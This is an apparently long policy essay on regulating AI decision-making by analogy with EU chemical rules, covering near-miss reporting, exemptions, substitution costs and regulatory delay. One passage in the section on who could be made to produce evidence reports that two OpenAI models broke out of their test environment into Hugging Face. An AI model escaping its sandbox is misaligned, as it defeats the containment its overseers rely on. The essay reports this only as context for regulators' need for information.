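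Near misses are a third source of evidence. When a reviewer finds that the software misread a log and rejects its recommendation to dismiss someone, the employer has a record of an error that harmed nobody. Such records from a thousand employers would give a regulator the denominator that press reports lack. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but its definition covers only events that have led to harm, which excludes near misses. Airlines in the EU, by contrast, must report near-collisions as well as crashes.

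Near-miss reports are reliable only if reviewers check the software's recommendations carefully. The manager who approved 200 warnings in an hour recorded no errors, and a regulator who relied on that record would conclude that the software was excellent. Employers might also discourage reviewers from rejecting recommendations if every rejection had to be reported to the regulator. A reporting duty should therefore come with random re-examination of approved cases, and the regulator should not fine an employer merely for reporting many near misses.

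### Who could be made to produce it

The people harmed by a decision usually know least about how it was made. The developer of the software has the test results, and the employer or insurer using it has the records of individual decisions. A regulator has neither unless it can demand them.

The EU has recently gained some powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced AI models, although its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A case in July showed why it might need them. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament,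 complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 reports. But access to a model won't reveal how a particular employer uses it to dismiss people, so the regulator also needs the employer's records.

One way to divide the burden of proof is to ask each side for the evidence it can obtain. The regulator would have to show how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone, which requires no confidential data. A company that wanted software to make the decision alone would then have to show how rarely the software errs. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, does something similar when the authorities establish a substance's hazard and an applicant has to justify a particular use.

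One objection to requiring evidence is that it would bar many harmless uses until someone had paid for a study. The cost would vary a great deal. A bank can easily show how often its cash machines wrongly refuse a withdrawal, because it has records of millions of transactions. A café owner who buys scheduling software has no such records and can't afford a trial, so the supplier should have to provide the evidence, since it can spread the cost over all its customers. The regulator could also require evidence only for decisions with serious consequences.

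Another objection is that companies will submit only favourable results. ClientEarth sees this problem in REACH, where authorities rely heavily on data from the companies that want to go on using a substance. Firms that sell alternatives rarely contradict them, for fear of damaging business relationships. AI regulators could require companies to announce each trial before it starts, so that they can't quietly drop the ones that go badly. Regulators could also keep some test cases secret. ClientEarth would also deny any later exemption to companies that fail to provide information. That would probably persuade more of them than another request, since they could no longer carry on as before by withholding evidence.

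### Testing software for firearms licences

The suggestion about firearms licences shows how much evidence such a duty might require. Suppose a supplier wants its software to grant licences without a police officer. The most important error for the public is approving someone a careful examiner would refuse, perhaps because of a history of threats. The police have old applications on file, so the supplier can test the software on them without issuing any licences.

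Suppose the state will accept one wrong approval per 1,000 gun licence applicants who should be refused. Software with exactly that error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 such applications (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so a clean result would be fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher. But if examiners refuse only 5% of applicants, the supplier needs 60,000 files to find 3,000 refusals. A small country might take many years to collect that many, so the supplier would have to combine files from several countries, which have different laws on who may own a gun.

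The examiners also make mistakes, and a file marked "refused" doesn't prove that the applicant was dangerous. At least two of them should therefore judge each test case again without seeing the original decision. The supplier would have to repeat the test after every major update. Applicants may also learn which answers get a better result from the software, and a test on old files can't detect this.

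If the Commission must provide such a study and none exists, firearms licensing stays off Annex III, as happened in 2026. If the supplier must provide it and none exists, a police officer continues to approve licences. The second outcome seems better here because police forces already employ people to make these decisions, and an applicant who waits a few more weeks for a gun loses much less than someone shot by a wrongly approved applicant.

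## Exemptions: when a barred use should still be allowed

A rule that reserved every power grid disconnection for people would need an exemption, because a failing grid must be dealt with before an engineer can respond, whereas a police officer can take weeks to decide on a firearms licence. Drafters must decide which uses to exempt, who may grant permission and how long it lasts. Chemical regulators have tried several arrangements, some of which have made exemptions much easier to end than others have.

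### Four forms of exemption

The simplest exemption is a carve-out, which drafters write into the entry itself. CDX's *EU Proposes New Restrictions on CMR Substances Under REACH* (2026) describes a draft addition to Annex XVII that would stop companies from selling certain toxic substances to the public, with one exception for nitrous oxide as a food additive. A carve-out requires no application and lasts until someone rewrites the entry, unless the drafters gave it an end date. It takes little work to run but is easy to abuse when it depends on the buyer's purpose, because people who buy nitrous oxide to whip cream, for example, can also inhale it as a drug.

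An authorisation, by contrast, covers only those who apply for it. Under REACH, the Commission attaches conditions and a review period, often of four to twelve years. A company that wants to continue must submit a review report at least 18 months before the period ends, and the authorisation then stays valid until the Commission decides. First-time applicants who meet their deadline may also keep using the substance while they wait for a decision, without the conditions an authorisation would impose. In the *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, could not rule out that some companies exploit the wait by submitting applications with too little information.

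A time-limited exemption lapses unless someone renews it. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, a country that still needs a listed chemical for a permitted purpose enters its name in a public register. The registration normally expires five years after the treaty's rules on that chemical take effect. The treaty's members can extend it by up to five years if the country explains why it still needs the chemical. Once no country remains registered for a particular exemption, none can register for it again. A REACH authorisation, by contrast, can outlast its review period because the Commission has not acted.

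An emergency exception lets the user act first and justify it afterwards. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, has had one since 1997 for methyl bromide, a pesticide. In an emergency, a country needs only to notify the treaty's secretariat to use up to 20 tonnes. Experts then assess whether the use was justified and report to the next meeting of the treaty's members. The experts can't undo the emissions, but the 20-tonne cap limits the damage a false claim can do.

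### The essential-use test

The Montreal Protocol also has the best-known test for deciding which uses deserve an exemption. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, which its members adopted in 1992, a use is essential only if it meets two conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
- No technically and economically feasible alternative exists that is acceptable for health and the environment.

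Even then, a country may produce the chemical only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks are not enough.

Companies can't apply directly. A government nominates the use, and a panel of experts recommends how much of the chemical to allow, for how long, and what steps would make alternatives available sooner. The treaty's members then decide. In later reports, the panel must also consider which essential uses no longer qualify, so a use can lose its exemption a few years after it is approved.

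In April 2024 the European Commission adopted nearly the same test for the most harmful chemicals. A use must meet both criteria (Agence Europe, *European Commission defines concept of “essential uses” of harmful chemical substances*). The Commission aims to end non-essential uses faster and allow more time for essential ones (Bergeson & Campbell, *EC Communication Defines Principles on Limiting Most Harmful Chemicals to Essential Uses*, 2024).

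The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept* (2024) also allows an alternative to perform less well than the harmful chemical, as long as its performance is acceptable to society. A weekend walker can manage with a jacket that lets in some rain after a few hours, but a firefighter can't accept a similar loss of protection. Mayer Brown's *The “Essential Use” Concept* (2024) explains that the criteria have no legal effect until legislation adopts them. The revision of REACH was the obvious place to do that, but the Commission has since shelved it.

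The most obvious alternative to software for a barred decision is a person. An employer who wants an exemption would therefore have to show that a person can't make the decision well enough, not just that software is cheaper or slightly more accurate. Most dismissals would fail this strict test immediately, since managers have always handled them.

### CFCs in asthma inhalers

Many asthma inhalers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel medicine into the lungs. Developed countries agreed to stop producing CFCs for most purposes from 1996, and developing countries from 2010. Inhalers qualified for an essential-use exemption because patients needed them and manufacturers had not yet replaced most of them with CFC-free versions.

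China's exemption for CFCs in inhalers was one of the last. The treaty's members allowed it less each year, from about 741 tonnes in 2011 to about 183 in 2015. China asked for none for 2016, and the exemption ended.

A government that wanted more CFCs had to request them and defend its need again every year, at a time when more and more patients were using other inhalers. For 2014, it had to submit its request at least nine months before the members' meeting in October 2013, and the panel had to report at least three months before the meeting. The decision on the 2014 requests, reproduced by UNEP, restates that CFC inhalers don't qualify where feasible alternatives exist.

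In 2000 the members also decided that new CFC inhalers for asthma would normally no longer qualify for the exemption in developed countries. Existing patients kept their medicine, but manufacturers had little reason to develop new products that used CFCs.

An exemption from a list of barred decisions could limit how many of them AI may make and lower the limit each year. While an insurer recruits clinicians, for example, a regulator might let it automate 10,000 refusals in the first year, 6,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third. The insurer would have to count its automated refusals, which would also give the regulator a record of how often the insurer uses the exemption.

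### An exemption that became permanent

Laboratories use small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals as solvents and reference samples. The Montreal Protocol's members exempted these uses in 1994 and then repeatedly extended the exemption, usually for a few years at a time. In 2019 they extended it indefinitely.

One reason was that the quantities were tiny and spread over many laboratories, so ending the exemption would have caused much trouble for little benefit. Another was that official test methods often prescribed a particular chemical, and a laboratory that switched might get results that its customers or the authorities wouldn't accept. The expiry date put pressure on the laboratories, but only the standards bodies could rewrite the methods and so remove the need for the exemption.

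The renewals weren't automatic, and the members withdrew the exemption from some uses for which other methods existed, such as testing water for oil and developing fingerprints. But an AI exemption could easily become permanent if nobody develops an alternative. Suppose a hospital is allowed to let software cancel appointments on its own because the supplier's product can't pause for a person's approval. The hospital will ask for a renewal each time, and the supplier has no reason to change the product. The regulator could make renewal depend on the supplier's progress toward adding an approval step, or bar the supplier from selling the same product to new hospitals.

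### Police cameras, emotions and minor tasks

The most elaborate exception in the AI Act concerns police use of live facial recognition in public places. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
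- preventing a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must also pass a law that permits such use, and it may choose not to.

A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand and strictly limit its duration, its area and the people sought. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they may start immediately, provided they request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Two national authorities receive notice of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports.

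This exception combines a carve-out, an authorisation and an emergency procedure. The emergency procedure is the weakest part, because the 24-hour limit applies only to the request for authorisation, not the court's answer. A search might be over before a judge has read the file, and deleting the data doesn't undo an arrest. But the Act also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output, so officers need other grounds to arrest somebody.

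The medical and safety exception for emotion recognition at work and in education requires no such approval. The supplier and the employer judge for themselves whether their purpose qualifies. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "safety" as the protection of life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. The Commission notes that an organisation using emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. The system also counts as high-risk, so its supplier will have to register it once the high-risk rules apply. Authorities will not learn from either duty how often an employer uses the system or for what purpose.

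Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act is an exception to the high-risk rules, not to a ban. It lets a supplier treat a system whose use is listed in Annex III as lower-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. Software that files job applications by date probably would.

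The supplier makes this judgement too, but it must record its reasons, register the system and show its assessment to the authorities on request. In 2026 European Union legislators simplified the registration but kept the duty to register, which a recital in the amending regulation calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". An inspector can therefore at least find out which companies have exempted themselves.

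### Consent, contracts and workplace safety

A company that relies on a contract or on consent to avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions also decides for itself, at first, whether the exception applies. It must tell people about the automation and be able to justify it to a data protection authority, but it doesn't enter its reliance on the exception in a public register. A person can withdraw consent, but the contract exception has no end date, even if the company could by now have hired someone to make the decisions. Where a law authorises the automation, parliament has decided to allow it and can set any time limit.

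California's newest exemption has even fewer safeguards. AB 1883, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), the ban does not prevent an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban.

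It is unclear whether this clause lets an employer infer emotions for safety reasons. Tobey and colleagues read it that way, summarising the bill as a ban that applies unless the tool is used to ensure safety. On a narrower reading, the clause only confirms that ordinary safety equipment, such as a camera above a dangerous machine, remains legal.

The bill's history supports both readings. In April, the bill allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). Legislators later deleted that condition, which suggests they wanted a wider exemption. But the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) suggest a narrower one. An intermediate summary listed safety among the bill's exemptions, while the summary of the signed law mentions only an exemption for certain aircraft,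 defence and space work.

The broader reading would leave little of the ban. A haulage company could say it monitors drivers for anger to prevent accidents, and an office could say it looks for distress to prevent violence. Neither would have to ask permission, keep a record or stop after a certain date. The exemption for defence and aircraft work is narrower, because the employer must reasonably need the tool to comply with a federal law or contract, which an inspector can ask to see.

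Local governments told the committee that an earlier, broader version of the bill could cover security cameras, key fobs and ID badges that collect data about staff incidentally, and they asked for a narrower one. Their worry was reasonable, but the final bill bans only two specific practices, so it no longer needs a loose safety clause to allow such devices.

| Exception | Who decides | Does it expire? | Is its use recorded? |
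|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of live facial recognition | A court or independent authority, for each use | Each approval does | Yes, each use |
| Emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons | The supplier and the employer | No | The system only, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Article 6(3) of the AI Act | The supplier | No | The system and the supplier's reasons |
| GDPR: contract or consent | The company, and the person who consents | No, but people can withdraw consent | In the company's own files |
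| GDPR: authorised by law | Parliament | Only if the law sets a date | As the law requires |
| AB 1883: safety | The employer | No | No |

### Isolating part of a power grid

On 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of Spain and Portugal collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. To stop a collapse from spreading, a grid operator can split the network to isolate the failing part. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every split, and the operator wants an exemption for an AI agent that would choose where to split the network.

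The agent easily meets the first condition of the essential-use test, since a long blackout threatens hospitals, water supplies and people who depend on medical equipment at home. The second condition is harder to meet. A person would react too slowly, but automatic relays already protect many grids, so the operator has to show that the agent prevents blackouts that the relays would not.

Suppose that without automatic protection, one blackout every ten years would leave 10 million people without power for six hours, a loss of 60 million person-hours. The agent would prevent it, but ten times a year it would also cut off 50,000 people for an hour by mistake, which adds up to 5 million person-hours over ten years. Compared with no protection, the agent would save 55 million person-hours. But if relays alone would stop 19 out of 20 such blackouts, the agent would save at most 3 million person-hours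 more than the relays do, while its mistakes would still cause 5 million person-hours of outages. The operator should then keep the relays and not get the exemption.

If the agent made only one mistake a year, the harm would fall to 500,000 person-hours and the exemption would be worthwhile. The regulator should still minimise the use, as the Montreal test requires. The regulator could let the agent open only switches that engineers had approved beforehand, cap the number of customers it may disconnect, and require a person to decide when to reconnect them. The agent would log every cut, and the exemption would lapse after, say, three years unless the operator showed that improved relays still couldn't do the job.

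Police officers can declare a case urgent and explain themselves to a judge the next day. A similar exception would work badly on the grid, where no person has time to declare the emergency, so the agent would in effect decide for itself when it no longer needed permission. The exemption should instead define the emergency by measurements, such as how fast the grid's frequency is falling. The operator must also protect those measurements from hackers, who could otherwise fake the signs of a blackout and lead the agent to cause a real one.

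### Whether exemptions swallow the rule

Critics argue that exemptions gradually turn a ban into a formality. A company that wants an exemption will pay lawyers to ask for it, while the employees or patients whom the ban protects may never hear of the request. Each exemption can sound reasonable by itself, yet together they may cover most of what the ban was meant to stop. Companies also learn to describe ordinary uses in the language of the exemption, and words such as "safety" and "necessary" are broad enough to cover many of them.

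Defenders of exemptions reply that without them, a list will be either short or ignored. It will be short if legislators include only decisions that nobody could ever have a good reason to automate, such as launching nuclear weapons. If they include more, some users will be unable to comply and will work around the rules. A manager who has to approve 200 warnings in an hour, for example, has in effect created an exemption with no application, limit or record. Governments also probably would not have agreed to end most CFC production in 1996 if that had meant taking inhalers away from people with asthma.

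The defenders are right that long lists need exemptions, but the inhaler example supports only exemptions with similar controls. Governments had to request the inhaler exemptions, independent experts examined the requests, and each permission specified a quantity and a year. AB 1883's safety clause has none of these controls, so someone can consistently support the inhaler exemptions and reject the clause.

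Strict procedures also have drawbacks. If every café that wanted to automate a minor scheduling decision had to convince a panel of experts, the panel would have less time for cases such as power grids, and most cafés would not bother to apply. Carve-outs are better for uses that do little harm even when someone abuses them. Where abuse could do serious harm, an outside body should approve the use in advance, or soon afterwards if the use cannot wait.

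California could improve its safety clause without setting up a panel. It could require an employer that infers emotions for safety reasons to tell the Labor Commissioner which tool it uses, which danger the tool addresses and when the use will end. The limit might be two years. An employer could write such a notice in an afternoon. If most notices came from offices and call centres rather than places with dangerous machinery, legislators would have good reason to narrow the clause.

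## What replaces a barred decision-maker, and who bears the cost

A company that gets no exemption has to replace whatever the list forbids. Chemical regulators call this substitution. Under REACH, many companies that want more time must first study possible substitutes. The laws on barred AI decisions require a person, but leave the employer to work out who that will be, what it will cost and whether the new arrangement is better than the old one.

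### Looking for an alternative

A company that can't show that it adequately controls a substance's risk must show, among other things, that no suitable alternative exists. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) explains what "suitable" means after the EU court's 2019 judgment on lead pigments. The alternative must be safer than the listed substance, and companies in the EU must be able to get enough of it, afford it and use it in practice, not just in a laboratory. It must also be ready by the sunset date, or by the date of the Commission's decision if the company applied late.

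An alternative sold in the EU may still not work for a particular applicant. A small metal-plating firm, for example, might need two years to pay for equipment its larger competitors already have. The Commission can then authorise the use if the benefits outweigh the risk and the firm submits a substitution plan, which sets out the steps it will take, with dates, reasons and the main uncertainties. A firm doesn't have to submit a plan if its use has no suitable alternative anywhere in the EU.

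The campaign group ChemSec argues that applicants have an incentive not to review the alternatives thoroughly, because they can lose the authorisation if they find a suitable one. One remedy is to require every user to plan. A working paper published by the European Commission (2024) considers more flexible and collaborative planning, partly modelled on the system in Massachusetts. Large users of listed toxic chemicals there must draw up plans for using less, but the law doesn't require them to carry the plans out.

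Under these tests, an insurer that wants software to refuse treatments couldn't claim that no alternative exists, because clinicians can judge the requests. It could argue only that it can't recruit enough of them yet, and it would have to give the regulator a plan with hiring dates. But REACH also requires the alternative to be safer. If the software makes fewer harmful mistakes than the clinicians, the clinicians fail that test, and the ban can rest only on the patient's claim to a human judgement.

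### What switching cost, and whether it happened

Applicants put the average cost of applying for authorisation at €200,000 for each use, according to ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021). Nobody had applied for almost half of the substances on the authorisation list, which suggests that many companies had switched to alternatives or given up, though some may have moved production outside the EU.

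ECHA also tried to measure the effect of listing, using Swedish records on 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. It compared the 36 that were on the authorisation list by the end with a mix of the others, weighted so that its volumes had followed the same path before the listing. Listing cut volumes by about 41% on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 3% to 64%, so the effect was probably real but could have been small. The study also covers only one country and doesn't record what companies used instead, so a switch to an equally harmful unlisted chemical would look like a success.

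In the survey in ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU*, companies consider restriction the most effective reason to replace a chemical, followed by authorisation. But the percentages in Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA survey identifies drivers and barriers of chemical substitution* are close together. About 19% of companies had acted after a restriction, 15% after a substance joined the Candidate List or the authorisation list, and 13% because customers asked.

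Estimates of the total cost depend heavily on who makes them and what they count. ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021) puts the cost of all restrictions proposed from 2010 to 2020 at €1.7 billion a year, most of it for substitution. The median restriction cost €6 million a year, but one cost up to €955 million, more than half the total. In the 12 cases where officials could price the health benefits, these came to €2.1 billion a year, against costs of €0.5 billion. All these figures are forecasts made while the restrictions were under discussion, and nobody has checked them against what companies later spent.

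The industry's own figures are much more alarming. *Action 4* (2025), a position paper from Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, estimates that a proposal to extend REACH's hazard-based shortcut to more types of harm would most likely affect products worth 28% of the industry's turnover. By its estimate, companies could replace or reformulate only about a third of these products, and even after substitution and exemptions, the industry could lose about 12% of its product portfolio by 2040. The figures come from Ricardo Energy & Environment's *Economic analysis of the impacts of the Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability*, which Cefic commissioned and which left out health and environmental benefits.

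ECHA's estimate covers restrictions that officials had actually proposed, while the one by Cefic's consultants covers a much broader reform that the Commission has since shelved, so the two don't contradict each other. They also don't settle the wider dispute, described by Ujaczki and Backmann, over whether strict chemical rules have hampered European manufacturing.

### Bisphenol A in till receipts

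Many shops print receipts on thermal paper, which turns black where the printer heats it. Manufacturers long used bisphenol A (BPA) to produce the colour. BPA harms reproduction and disrupts hormones, and people who handle receipts absorb it through their skin. The EU has restricted BPA in thermal paper since January 2020.

EEB (2023) reports that ECHA's economic committee estimated the cost of substitution at 20 to 60 euro cents per working EU citizen a year. The committee doubted that the benefits were worth that much, but recognised that the restriction would spread a small cost over everyone while protecting a small group, mainly cashiers. EEB objects that REACH does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. The Commission went ahead with the restriction despite the committee's doubts.

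Much of the industry then switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative that did the same job but wasn't on the list. In January 2023, three years after the restriction took effect, the EU put BPS on the Candidate List because it too harms reproduction and disrupts hormones. Shops had paid for a change that did cashiers little good. Replacing a listed substance with an unlisted one that proves about as harmful is called regrettable substitution.

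Switzerland avoided this mistake by banning both chemicals in thermal paper in 2020. The EU learned from it too, and its 2024 rules on food packaging ban BPA and restrict any other bisphenol that officials have classified as a serious hazard of the same kind. If a manufacturer switches to another bisphenol, the restriction doesn't apply until someone has studied that chemical and officials have classified it.

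### Listing a whole group

The proposed EU restriction of PFAS goes further and doesn't wait for a study of each chemical. It defines the group by structure, broadly as any substance with at least one carbon atom of a certain type that carries only fluorine, so a newly invented PFAS would fall under it automatically. According to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, the proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals.

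The five countries behind it chose this approach because companies tend to replace regulated PFAS with very similar ones, according to *Restriction of Per- and Polyfluorinated Alkyl Substances (PFAS)* by BAuA, the German authority. The countries assume that the less studied members of the group share the harmful properties of the others. The European Court of Auditors confirms that bans on single PFAS often lead to regrettable substitution. It also found that each restriction takes five years on average, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of these chemicals.

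The restriction is not yet law. ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion in March 2026, and its economic committee followed on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the procedure formally began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Both committees think the existing rules are inadequate, and the economic committee supports a ban with exemptions for justified uses, according to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026). ECHA is due to send the opinions to the Commission by the end of the year. The Commission will then make a proposal, and the member states will vote on it. The legislation should follow in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

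Industry objects mainly to the breadth. *On the UPFAS-Restriction Proposal* (2026), a legal opinion published by the Federation of German Industries (BDI), argues that REACH doesn't permit restricting such a group at all and that the EU's courts could annul the restriction. BDI also complains that nobody has assessed the risks of specific uses, and that the proposal has no general exemption for fluoropolymers, a family of plastics that includes the coating on non-stick pans. Drug companies make similar objections in EFPIA's *Evidence shows more than 600 essential medicines at risk*. They count at least 47,677 marketing authorisations worldwide that the original proposals would affect, although an affected medicine won't necessarily disappear.

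Exemptions can meet many of these objections, but each one needs evidence and an argument. Cefic calls this "policy by derogation", citing the exemption for nitrous oxide in whipped cream. The proposal's breadth has also held up narrower action. The auditors note that nobody has started a new EU procedure to restrict any other PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. The case for the group is still strong because all its members share the hazard of persistence. A group with less in common would be harder to defend.

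### Four ways to replace the software

An employer whose software may no longer decide alone has at least four options, and legislators usually have only one of them in mind.

| Replacement | Errors | Delay | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who examines each case | The person's own, which may be more or fewer than the software's | Days or weeks if staff are short | High |
| An older scoring tool outside the legal definition | Probably more than a newer system's | None | Low |
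| Nominal sign-off | Almost all of the software's | Slight | Low |
| No decision | None on paper, but some people miss out | Indefinite | Lost business, or nothing |

The older tool is the closest equivalent to BPS. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules people have written. An employer could therefore replace a trained model with a table that adds five points for a degree and deducts three for a gap in employment. The table would fall outside Annex III, yet it would mark down every applicant who had taken time off to raise a child. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind, and California's definition in SB 947 covers many simple scores.

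Simple tools can do great harm. From 2016, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what the person had reported every two weeks. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits in the winter appeared to have earned money all year. The government used this simple averaging to unlawfully demand money from more than 400,000 people.

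Sometimes nobody makes the decision. A lender that earns $5 on a small loan can't pay a clerk $7.50 to assess the application, so it may stop offering such loans, and the people who needed them will not appear in any record of wrongful refusals. But making no decision can be an improvement, because software makes it easy to punish people for things no manager would previously have bothered to look into. If a warehouse manager had to investigate each of the 200 warnings for idle time before sending it, she might send 20.

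### Whether a person does better

The evidence on people's own judgement is not very favourable. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li, studied 15 companies that introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs, which managers could overrule. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. But the more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave. On average, then, managers seem to have overruled it more because of their own mistakes or preferences than because they knew something the test missed.

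Staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire, and a manager may have had a reason to accept a shorter stay. The study also doesn't show that the test was fair to the people it rated badly. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a person is automatically the safer alternative, and the test was much simpler than current AI.

Pairing a person with the software doesn't reliably solve this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since then, so cases where the AI is better have probably become more common.

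An employer can also let AI gather the information and leave the decision to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which either a recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and more of them were still in the job a month later. A rule that reserves only the decision for a person would allow this arrangement, which saves recruiters time on the part of hiring where they add the least.

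### Ten thousand decisions a month

Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a month that a new law reserves for people. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 2,500 hours, which requires about 16 full-time staff at 160 hours a month per person. At 30 seconds each, it takes about 83 hours, or roughly half of one person's time.

At $30 an hour, careful review costs $75,000 a month and nominal sign-off costs $2,500. Managers can drift from the first toward the second without being cynical or ever deciding to stop reviewing properly. They may begin with 16 reviewers, notice that most cases look routine, leave a few vacancies unfilled and set a target for cases per hour. After a year, the company has four reviewers who each handle 2,500 cases a month, spending just under four minutes on each case.

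The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh this incentive. Each nominal sign-off saves 14.5 minutes, worth $7.25. At $500 per violation, the amount set in SB 947, the authorities would have to penalise more than 1.45% of nominal sign-offs before careful review became cheaper. For this company, that means 145 penalties a month. An authority that receives a few complaints a year will impose far fewer.

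A company that does insist on careful review may make people wait longer for decisions. With only ten reviewers, it can decide 6,400 cases a month, and the queue grows by 3,600 each month. After six months, 21,600 people are waiting, and the last in line will wait more than three months for an answer. If the cases are claims for sick pay, the claimants bear most of the burden of a rule intended to protect them.

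One-directional entries require much less human review. If software may approve requests but not refuse them, and it approves 80% of 10,000, people review only the other 2,000, which takes 500 hours, or about three staff.

### Why small firms pay more

Fifteen minutes of review costs a small firm about the same as a large one. But the small firm pays more per decision overall because some costs don't shrink with the number of decisions, such as training reviewers, writing a procedure and setting up records that an inspector can check. If these come to $12,000 a year, they add 10 cents to each decision at the company with 10,000 decisions a month and $10 at a firm with 100. The smaller firm then pays $17.50 per decision in all, more than twice as much as its larger competitor.

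Small firms also lack suitable reviewers. In a shop with eight employees, the only person with the authority to review a dismissal may be the owner who wanted it. When she is on holiday, either the decisions wait or someone without the necessary knowledge approves them. Small firms are therefore the most tempted to rely on nominal sign-off, and they are also the least likely to be inspected.

Exempting small firms would be a poor solution, though the easiest, because losing a job hurts their employees just as much. REACH offers a better model. It lets a supplier apply for authorisation on behalf of its customers, so that hundreds of small workshops don't each spend €200,000. Trade associations could similarly employ trained reviewers for their members to share. These reviewers would know less about each workplace and would have to ask more questions, which is good when someone may be dismissed.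 But members should pay them by the hour rather than by the case, or the reviewers will again have a reason to spend only 30 seconds on each one.

### Listing groups of decisions

If companies can avoid an entry by relabelling a decision or switching to a similar one, legislators might list the whole group of related decisions, much as the EU proposes to restrict PFAS chemicals as a group. For example, an entry could bar software from making any decision that ends or reduces a person's paid work, rather than only dismissals.

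Article 22 of the GDPR already works somewhat like this, because it covers decisions based on their effects rather than by name. This leaves uncertainty about which effects are significant enough to be covered.

Decisions are harder to group than chemicals, because a laboratory can test for carbon and fluorine, but the decisions in a group share only an effect. An entry covering any reduction in paid work would stop a ski resort's software from cancelling shifts when there is no snow, a forklift from locking out a driver whose licence expired yesterday, and a rota program from moving one hour of a Tuesday shift to a colleague. In a retail chain with 2,000 staff, software that adjusts each person's rota five times a month makes 10,000 decisions a month. Reviewing them all carefully would again take 16 full-time staff, and the chain would almost certainly turn to nominal sign-off. A group that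 is too wide weakens protection even for serious cases, because reviewers would see them among thousands of trivial ones.

A threshold would keep the group but remove most of the trivial cases. The entry might apply only when software takes away more than a quarter of someone's usual hours over four weeks, whatever the employer calls it. The drafters would have to define "usual". If it meant the previous four weeks, software could cut an employee from 160 hours to 121, then to 91 and then to 69 without ever exceeding the threshold, though she would have lost more than half her income. If it meant her average over the year before the first cut, the second cut would exceed the threshold and require a person. If 300 of the chain's 10,000 monthly changes exceeded the threshold, reviewing them all carefully would take 75 hours a month, less than half of one person's time. The ski resort would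 still need an exemption for the weather.

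## How long listing takes, and what changes in the meantime

Regulatory lag is the time between evidence that a list should change and the date the change applies. It has four stages: someone notices a harm, officials assess it, a body with the power to change the list decides, and companies get time to adapt. Measuring each stage separately is useful because hiring more scientists, for instance, won't speed up a proposal that is waiting for a vote.

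### Thirty months on paper

REACH sets deadlines for most steps in a restriction. Once a member state or ECHA announces that it will propose one, it has a year to submit the proposal, and ECHA's committees have another year to give their opinions. The Commission then has three months to draft the restriction. After the member states vote on the draft, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object.

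The *Restrictions Roadblock report* (Hermann, Duguy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the procedure should take no more than 30 months. The four time limits add up to exactly that (12 + 12 + 3 + 3), which leaves no time for the member states to disagree. Before 2020, the procedure took an average of five years and seven months.

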